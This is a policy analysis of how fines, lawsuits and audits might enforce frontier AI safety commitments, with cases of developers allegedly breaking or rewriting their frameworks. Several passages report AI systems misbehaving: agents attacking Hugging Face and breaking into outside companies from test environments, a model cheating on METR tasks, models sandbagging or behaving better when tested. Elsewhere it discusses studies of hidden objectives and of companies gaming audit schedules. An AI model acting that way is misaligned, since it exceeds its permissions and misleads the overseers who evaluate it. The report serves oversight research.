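The bill would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A developer that left three required tests undone for 30 days could owe $90 million, if each counted as a separate violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying such an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful defiance would be a crime. As the summary describes it, the bill, unlike SB 53, would count a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if no one was hurt.

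Under SB 53, a violation that an auditor finds after a year costs the developer no more than one found after a day, unless a court counts it as several violations. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily fine, it could cost 365 times as much. A daily fine therefore gives a developer a reason to correct a violation early, but only if the developer expects auditors to find it eventually.

The July version would have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. According to the summary, it targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws. On November 19, Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, and under the outline more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July penalties are therefore provisional. The politics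 are also uncertain because Democrats take control of Congress in January, while President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and the accord of September 29 follows that approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review notes that it imposes no penalties, designates no agency to supervise compliance and does not require the companies to publish their audit reports. It does say that turning these steps into law may make sense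 over time.

A company that signed and did nothing might still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, reports the view that the FTC can act against a company that breaks a public commitment. Such a case would resemble the consumer-protection claim in Bonta's suit. The penalty is weak at first, however, because in most cases the FTC cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company violates the order.

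The accord's wording would make such a case harder. It calls for "robust" controls, and Cato asks who would decide whether a company's controls meet that standard, and whether a favorable audit would protect the company from legal action. A company that promised to hire an outside auditor and never did would be much easier to pursue than one with poor controls. Developers that never signed the accord made no promise that they could be accused of breaking.

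### How large the fines are

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the most California can fine it for one violation, in about 11 minutes, and $3 million in a little over half an hour. A fine of $1 million a day would be less than 1 percent of its daily revenue. A fine of 3 percent of its annual revenue would be $1.4 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

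The EU could not have fined Anthropic that last amount in 2026, because Article 101 uses a developer's actual worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. A run rate projects revenue from a recent period, often a month, over a whole year, so for a fast-growing company the preceding year's turnover can be much lower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* put Anthropic's run rate at nearly $20 billion earlier in 2026. If a developer's turnover in the preceding year had been $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, however quickly the developer was growing when the Commission imposed it. For a company like Google, though, worldwide turnover includes businesses that have little to do with frontier models.

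Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, argues that SB 53's maximum penalty does little to deter companies of this size. The argument is sound, but the penalty is better compared with what the developer gains from the violation than with its revenue. Even a very rich company would obey a rule with a $1 million fine if breaking it gained only $50,000 and a sanction was likely. A late document or a missing signature may be a violation of that kind.

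California's maximum fine, however, would not deter the developer in the earlier invented example, which gained $92 million by skipping a three-week test before a major release. With the poor auditor, the expected fine would be only $100,000 higher for violating than for complying. A perfect auditor, with an enforcer that always acted on its reports, would raise this difference to $1 million, but better auditing can't deter a violation when the penalty is smaller than the gain.

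With a fine of $1.4 billion, whether the developer runs the test can depend on the auditor's quality. Under the poor auditor, the probability of a deserved sanction is 0.10 higher than that of a wrongful one, so the fine provides about $140 million in deterrence. That exceeds the $92 million gain from skipping the test, but not the $302 million gain when a rival launches. Under the middling auditor, the same fine provides about $630 million in deterrence, so the developer runs the test in both cases. These figures assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, which it would probably reserve for serious cases.

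A developer that commits a violation risks more than a fine. A lawsuit takes up executives' time and may expose embarrassing documents, and customers may leave. The government can also restrict a company's access to a market, which could cost a frontier developer far more than $1 million. Cato cites export controls affecting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a de facto market ban, and complains that the accord leaves the government free to use such measures with little justification. A sanction that the government can impose for reasons unrelated to safety may frighten developers without giving them much reason to keep a particular commitment.

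### Investigations and lawsuits

New York and Illinois have no enforcement record because their laws have not taken effect. In California, the main action is Bonta's suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He subpoenaed the company during an investigation before suing, and is seeking an injunction and civil penalties. The claims described earlier rest on consumer-protection and nuisance law and do not depend on SB 53.

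SB 53 would in any case have suited Bonta's case poorly, because its penalty clause provides only for fines and he wants a court to change how OpenAI conducts its tests. The attack is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under the law. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but SB 53's ban on breaking one's framework covers only the framework that the law requires a developer to publish, which may not include every promise in those policies.

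Bonta filed in November 2026, the same month that the four nonprofits sued five developers, and neither case is likely to produce a judgment soon. The states' frontier AI laws do not give private plaintiffs another way to sue. New York's penalty clause expressly creates no private right to sue, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the Illinois law, has a similar provision.

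Congress cannot fine a developer, but it can demand documents and testimony. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers have promised oversight of AI companies after winning both chambers in November. Senator Ed Markey predicted a large number of subpoenas. Democrats also won attorney general offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio, and those offices may bring more suits like Bonta's. This enforcement is only promised, so a developer deciding today whether to skip a test can reasonably discount it.

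### Commitments that developers have allegedly broken

Most of the evidence on whether developers follow their frameworks comes from individual cases. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American AI companies promised to maintain and adhere to frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger particular safeguards. They have largely kept the promise to maintain frameworks, which is the easiest part to check. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. The report also found that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain and that outsiders had done little to assess compliance.

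Gallagher describes alleged failures by xAI, OpenAI and Google. It is a critic's account and includes some of the companies' replies.

The xAI case is the simplest because the company committed to a numerical limit. In February 2025 it published a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline it had set itself. In that version, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

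Gallagher replies that such models may pose a greater risk of loss of control because they act more independently. The explanation would also let a developer exempt any model it could describe as specialized. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit. The score alone is not enough to tell whether xAI made the model more honest to comply or trained it to do well on this particular test. SB 53 was not yet law when xAI released the coding model, so the company risked its reputation but not a fine under that law.

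OpenAI's case arose in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. The company classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this classification should have triggered safeguards under OpenAI's safety framework against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on a later page it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

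OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust way to evaluate this long-range autonomy, so under its reading the safeguards might never come into use.

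Gallagher does not accuse OpenAI of breaching SB 53. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would have to establish that the document in question was OpenAI's framework under the law and that it required the missing safeguards. Good faith would not necessarily protect OpenAI, because SB 53 excuses false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. The maximum penalty for one violation would be $1 million.

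The dispute with Google is over whether it released a new model. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Deep Think's score on a difficult reasoning benchmark rose to 84.6 percent, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations and found the mode safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update, and that the public had therefore used that model for seven days without a published evaluation.

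That inference is plausible but unproven, and an auditor with access to Google's deployment records could probably settle it quickly. The legal question would be harder to settle because SB 53 lets developers influence when they must report. The law requires them to publish a report on a new or "substantially modified" model no later than its release, but it also has them describe in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

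### Commitments that developers have rewritten

A developer that no longer wants to run a test it committed to can break the commitment or change it. The test is not run in either case, but only breaking the commitment violates SB 53. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, but the new version does not have to be as strict as the old one. The law also appears to allow a developer to drop a test, release the model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. Illinois's earlier text has the same 30-day rule.

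The most important example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause development if a model reached certain capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which was that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

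Karnofsky had helped design the policy he was now explaining away, so he is not a neutral source, but his account bears directly on penalties. The pause was in effect a very large penalty that Anthropic would have imposed on itself only if its own staff concluded that a model was dangerous. The more that conclusion would hurt the company, the more pressure there would be to avoid reaching it. A government that attached a large fine to the same finding could put similar pressure on the developer's staff, and perhaps on its auditor.

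Removing the pledge did not breach SB 53, partly because Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before the law took effect in order to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. The detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that Anthropic could change without even the 30-day notice.

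The maximum fine seems too small to explain this caution by itself. If a detailed framework led to ten accidental violations a year and a thin one led to two, each fined the full $1 million, the thin framework would save $8 million a year, or about an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue at the May rate. The company may have cared more about being found in breach of a safety law than about the fine, or its lawyers may have advised it to promise no more than the law required. Fines on the EU's scale would give a developer a much stronger financial reason to promise less.

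Josephine Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, argues that penalizing developers for breaching their own frameworks creates a perverse incentive, because it rewards frameworks that are easy to satisfy. In the compliance condition, a developer can therefore avoid the fine without running the test by rewriting its framework. A larger fine makes violation less attractive, but it may lead the developer to rewrite the framework rather than comply with it. Better auditors have the same limitation when they check a developer against its own framework. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that it complied.

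A developer that rewrites its framework still has to justify the change publicly, and a misleading justification could itself be a violation. The developer may also lose the trust of customers and employees, as it might if it broke the commitment. There are also good reasons to let developers rewrite their frameworks. Gallagher reports Dean Ball's view that the lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best ones. A developer that finds a better test for biological-weapons risk should be able to replace the old one without asking a legislature.

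The FRONTIER Act is designed to keep some of this flexibility while limiting how far a framework can weaken. The new Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for every framework, and IVOs would assess whether the largest developers followed their safeguards and whether those safeguards were good enough. Safeguards would count as good enough if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Competent auditors could easily disagree about that, though they should usually agree about whether a developer ran a test.

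### Why the record cannot isolate the effect of penalties

Comparing the xAI release, which came before SB 53, with the OpenAI and Google releases, which came after it, can't show whether the law's fines work. A critic selected all three because something appeared to have gone wrong. Nobody has counted the releases for which developers followed their frameworks, so there are no violation rates to compare. Competition and model capabilities also changed between August 2025 and February 2026, and the three commitments were quite different.

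Comparing places does not help much either, because the same few companies sell the same models in California, New York and Europe, and a developer usually decides once whether to test a model before releasing it everywhere. If it runs the test, the reason could be the EU's potential billion-dollar fine, California's $1 million fine or neither. When New York's law takes effect in January, it will add to the penalties that nearly every frontier developer faces, leaving few similar companies outside it for comparison.

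Compliance rates are an unreliable measure of safety when developers can rewrite their promises. Suppose a developer promises ten tests and runs eight. After a legislature raises the fine, it promises five and runs all five. Its compliance rate has risen from 80 to 100 percent, but it runs three fewer tests. To learn whether penalties improve safety, a researcher would have to track a fixed list of practices over time, regardless of what the developer had promised.

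Penalties can also affect what the public learns. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, a commentary supporting the FRONTIER Act, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the 2026 hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is somewhat overstated, since Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, but it fits the Anthropic incidents well. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without its noticing. If such a disclosure could have led to a large fine, Anthropic might have searched less thoroughly. A fine for failing to report would counteract this only if someone could discover the omission.

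A change in auditing may be easier to study than a change in penalties. In 2028, Illinois will begin to require annual audits while keeping its maximum fines the same. If auditors then report previously undisclosed violations, their reports will at least show how much was missing from the earlier record. However, developers will have had almost 18 months' notice to rewrite the frameworks that auditors judge them against.

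## What auditor quality consists of and how well AI audits detect violations

An audit of a frontier developer can last three weeks and cover one model, or last several years and cover the whole company. An auditor with years of access will find violations that one with three weeks misses, so knowing only that a developer is audited gives little indication of its risk of being caught.

The standard definition of auditor quality comes from finance. *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), by the economist Linda DeAngelo, defines it as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. An auditor that discovers 80 percent of breaches and reports half of those has a quality of 0.40. This probability is the product of the detection and reporting terms in the formula for qV. Discovery depends mainly on the auditor's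 skill, access and effort, and reporting depends mainly on its independence from the client.

DeAngelo's definition does not account for false accusations. An auditor that accused every client of every possible breach would score 1.0, although its reports would be worthless. The definition therefore needs a third part, the probability that the auditor accuses a developer that complied.

Even a low probability of false accusation matters when violations are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 releases break the developer's safety framework, and that the auditor discovers and reports 80 percent of violations but also accuses 5 percent of compliant releases. The auditor would make 40 correct accusations and about 48 false ones, so more than half of its accusations would be false. If it accused only 1 percent of compliant releases, about four in five of its accusations would be correct.

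### What an auditor needs to discover a violation

As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access to AI models, according to Brundage and colleagues. They could send a model prompts and read its answers, which is little more than a paying customer can do. White-box access also lets evaluators examine the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and gray-box access falls between the two. Deeper access to the model would still not reveal that a company had skipped a test, so auditors also need to see the company's records and talk to the people who wrote them.

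Auditors with access to internal systems can find vulnerabilities quickly. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. An ordinary customer could not have done this. For a broader report in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and review non-public evidence.

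Employees may know of a violation that the records do not show and still not tell an auditor. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, list several reasons: employees may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or stand to gain financially from the model's release.

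In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who it said had violated its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right that they are afraid, auditors will learn less from OpenAI's staff, even if the auditors' formal access stays the same and the company's account of the firings is correct.

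The expertise an auditor needs depends on the violation. An accounting firm can routinely trace an approval form back to a test log, but judging whether a shortened biological-weapons test was still adequate takes a specialist. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly on compliance reviews and low on knowledge of AI, and give specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research the opposite ratings. They suggest combining the two, although this costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible for the conclusion. Jefferson Public Radio cites guidelines for policymakers under which evaluators would also draw on experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety, and would examine the incentives inside AI companies.

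Even an expert auditor cannot show that a developer broke a commitment if the commitment is too vague. A 2025 version of Anthropic's policy stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. No auditor could find a violation of this clause, because "may" allows the company not to ask. Homewood and colleagues recommend that developers replace such clauses with conditional requirements, so that a particular test result would require them to consult an expert. Auditors could help by listing the commitments they found too vague to check.

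An auditor can also reach a correct conclusion about the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several forms. An auditor may examine the developer's safest model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company. The developer may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply to the product. A model that is safe alone may be dangerous when software lets it take many actions in sequence. A company may also secure its public service but store its model weights carelessly.

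Internal use of models is an especially important gap in audits. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so an auditor who examined only OpenAI's publicly released models would have had no reason to look there. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training, not just before release.

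### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit can tell how much confidence it justifies. They describe the uncertainty in their cost estimates as very high.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, mostly from outside, and a few company documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
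| 2: moderate | Months at least | Important systems in more depth, decision records, samples of test logs, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Every system, record and decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
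| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, checks of computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. It runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities and checks whether the company's documents match the company's stated policies. The auditor could notice if a developer had skipped its biological-weapons test and left an obvious gap in the file, but the developer would probably pass if it had filled the gap with the previous version's results. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at this level, and concede that some other fields would not call such work an audit.

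At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It repeats some of the developer's internal tests, reads release checklists and interviews staff about how they make decisions in practice. It also checks that the model it examined is the one the public is using, which would help in a dispute like the one over Google's Deep Think. Brundage and colleagues say such an audit could conclude, for example, that a company followed its required checks before a particular release. That would directly answer whether the developer skipped the test, but only for the releases the auditor examined. If the auditor examined five of a developer's 20 releases, chosen at random, it would have a one in four chance of including the release with the skipped test.

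A level 3 auditor has continuous access to internal communications about safety and can examine any system or decision, so it could learn before a release that a test was being skipped. Level 4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that a capable opponent is trying to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Several independent teams would inspect facilities at short notice and check the hardware for tampering. These measures would add little in the case of the skipped test unless the developer was willing to falsify its own monitoring.

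In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected level 2 to become practical in the first half of 2026, and thought that with significant investment, level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. The levels describe what an auditor should be able to find, but nobody has measured how many violations auditors find at each one. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that might carry out such audits, so an independent test of the levels would be useful.

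OpenAI's newest arrangement with outside evaluators shows why deep access is not enough. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, 2026. Depending on the evaluation, these assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models, and may talk to OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

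Apollo's access seems at least as deep as level 2 in places, but its questions are narrow. It will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. Apollo could answer these questions without learning whether OpenAI had run a biological-weapons test that its framework required.

The agreement also limits what Apollo can report. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees, such as an engineer's claim that a test never took place, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, say that OpenAI declined to confirm a point. The rule may keep true accusations out of the report as well as false ones based on rumor. OpenAI had broader control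 over what was published about an earlier evaluation. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### How a review of a safety framework would run

A compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, is the type of audit that would most directly detect a skipped test. The developers Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews when Homewood and colleagues described how one might work.

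The reviewer first turns the framework into something it can check. If the framework promises "testing for biological-weapons risk before every release", the reviewer could grade that sentence directly as met, partly met or not met. This takes little work and is easy for outsiders to understand, but it leaves much to interpretation.

Alternatively, the company could break the promise down into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. These might require that a named employee is responsible for the test, that a log shows a completed test of the exact version released, and that the approval form refers to that log. The reviewer would check a random selection. Homewood and colleagues expect controls to improve compliance because employees find them easier to follow than a vague promise. However, controls can be expensive to create and may be too rigid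 when new risks appear.

They also consider grading the company's processes on a maturity scale, from "reactive" to "optimized". This would encourage a developer to improve its testing in general. It seems less suitable for detecting a single violation, because a company with mature processes may still skip one test before a rival's launch.

The reviewer then needs evidence, which Homewood and colleagues divide into four groups:

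- Structural evidence, such as organization charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself.
- Procedural evidence includes internal reports and approval emails. This is where the reviewer might find an old test result attached to a new release.
- Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff, attending meetings and following a task from start to finish.
- Technical evidence includes system logs and test results, which could prove that the developer had never tested the released version.

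A developer could choose the "minimalist" review described by Homewood and colleagues, in which a large accounting firm judges the framework as written, using only structural evidence. The developer announces that a review took place but doesn't delay any release for the result. Such a review would almost certainly miss the skipped test. Homewood and colleagues' comprehensive version adds specialists, uses all four kinds of evidence and detailed controls, and delays certain actions until the developer complies in key areas.

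That version and the next less ambitious one would both be annual. If a developer skipped a test the day after one review, the next reviewer might not discover it until almost a year after the model's release. A review before each major release would catch the omission in time to prevent the harm, but it would cost more and could delay the launch.

Reviews may also prevent violations that the reviewer would never have found. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and some told auditors about problems they had not told senior management. Nobody has yet shown the same effect at AI developers.

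### How accurately evaluators can measure a model

Some commitments depend on what a model can do. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain score on a capability test. An auditor who can't measure that score reliably can't tell whether the developer broke the promise.

When a model scores close to a limit, chance can determine whether an audit finds a violation. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent on an honesty test for which xAI had set a limit of 50 percent. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. An auditor who gave the same model a new set of similar questions could easily find it above the limit.

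A larger problem arose in June 2026, when METR tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can run. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had evaluated, according to R&D World. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts, as METR (2026) reported:

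| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement and formed its view partly from other test scores that OpenAI shared. If a framework had required extra safeguards above a hypothetical threshold of 50 hours, METR's standard method would have put the model below the threshold and both alternatives would have put it above. METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought, so black-box access was not the problem. Developers could avoid some such disputes by specifying in advance how to score cheating, but that would not make the measurement more reliable.

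Test results may also be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, added that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to systems of several agents. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, falsely reassuring the auditor.

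Making tests more realistic is expensive. One evaluator told Axios that to test whether models can exploit serious unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. An AI company suggested that its model could search for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it would point the model at real software that other people depend on.

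Realistic tests can also go wrong. In 2026, models in tests run with Irregular, an outside contractor, reached real companies. Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins late, which showed that people who run a test can misunderstand what the model did in it, even when the model has left the test environment.

### Blind tests of auditors

The best way to measure how often auditors detect a problem is to plant one and see who finds it. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who did not know what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but four teams and one model are far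 too few to conclude that auditors with such access usually succeed.

A later experiment led by the UK AI Security Institute, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), was less encouraging. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their real ability, and a second team could not reliably distinguish these from the honest ones. The most promising method was to train each model briefly on a correct answer, which brought out the hidden ability. However, this sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who treated improvement as proof of deception would have made false accusations. A detection rate alone is therefore a poor measure of an auditor, because a method that detects more violations can also produce more false accusations.

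Both experiments concern hidden properties of models. Finding a skipped test is easier in one way, because logs and witnesses should exist, but harder in another, because the developer decides which of them the auditor sees. A cooperative developer could test its auditors by secretly removing a few test logs and counting how many the auditors reported missing. It could also misfile some genuine logs and count the false accusations that followed. Nobody appears to have published such a test at a frontier developer, so the detection rates in the compliance calculations remain guesses.

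### What developers can hide between audits

An auditor's detection rate also depends on how well the developer can predict the auditor's work. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a safety or performance figure in 12 successive periods while an auditor checks some of the reports. The simulation shows how misreporting could escape an auditor, but not how often this happens at real companies, since it includes none.

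The simplest way for a company to evade detection is to tell the truth only when an audit is coming. If it knows that the auditor will check periods 3, 6, 9 and 12 out of 12, it can exaggerate in the other eight and never be caught. Choosing the four periods at random helps only if the schedule stays secret. In that case, a company that exaggerates in three periods has about a 75 percent chance of being audited in at least one of them.

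The company can also avoid detection by reporting on too few cases. Burnat and Davidson's auditor allows for chance by flagging a reported figure only if it differs from the true one by more than a margin, which shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose a company reports a figure of 40 percent, exaggerated by 5 percentage points. If the report covers 1,000 cases, the margin is about 3 points and the auditor flags the figure. With only 100 cases, the margin is nearly 10 points and the exaggeration passes. Requiring a minimum sample would solve this, but checking every period would not.

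Their setting resembles online platforms more than frontier AI, but the same weaknesses could affect an annual audit. A developer that knows when the auditors will arrive can schedule its most careful releases for that period, or run a shortened test that produces too little data to contradict its claims. Unannounced checks and minimum standards for evidence could therefore improve detection even without more skilled auditors or more staff.

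### How many auditors there are

Few organizations can currently audit a frontier developer, and those that can are small. METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, has grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI is large by these standards. If METR assigned six people to each audit, its entire staff could conduct about eight at a time, with nobody left to develop new tests.

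Funding for AI auditors is growing faster than the supply of qualified people. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round the same month. METR's commitments would pay for about 70 level 2 audits at $1 million each, but finding enough people who understand both frontier models and auditing will probably take longer than raising the money. Larger firms could supply some of them. Anthropic is paying to bring in staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

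### Whether regulators can use the findings

Even an accurate audit report has little effect if the enforcer can't understand it or demand more evidence. Of the main public bodies, the EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers, because the European Commission, which it is part of, can fine developers who withhold information. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, but developers take part voluntarily and neither body can fine them. Brundage and colleagues note that a few government institutes have nevertheless seen more material than most private evaluators, including chains of thought and internal documents. They argue in the same paper that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts to audit frontier AI themselves, and should mainly supervise private auditors.

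How many staff a regulator needs depends on how much of the auditing it does. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm was great or uncertain, checking was costly and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved at every stage, while private auditors did most of the auditing of company accounts and radio devices.

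For seven of the American systems, Stein and colleagues estimated how many staff the public body employed for auditing, then scaled the number to a US AI industry worth $25 billion:

| Field | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
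| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

Stein and colleagues conclude that the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of public auditors if advanced AI proves as risky and concentrated as the industries at the top of the table. Collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen people. They acknowledge that the estimate is rough. The scaled figures for the top three fields alone range from 100 to 2,000, and they measure how many people regulators employ, not whether that number is enough to find violations.

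The $25 billion figure is also out of date, since Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026. Scaling aviation's staff to $47 billion would give roughly 1,100 to 1,700 auditors instead of 600 to 900. This probably exaggerates the need, because the number of frontier developers has not grown as fast as their revenue and a larger company does not necessarily need proportionally more audits.

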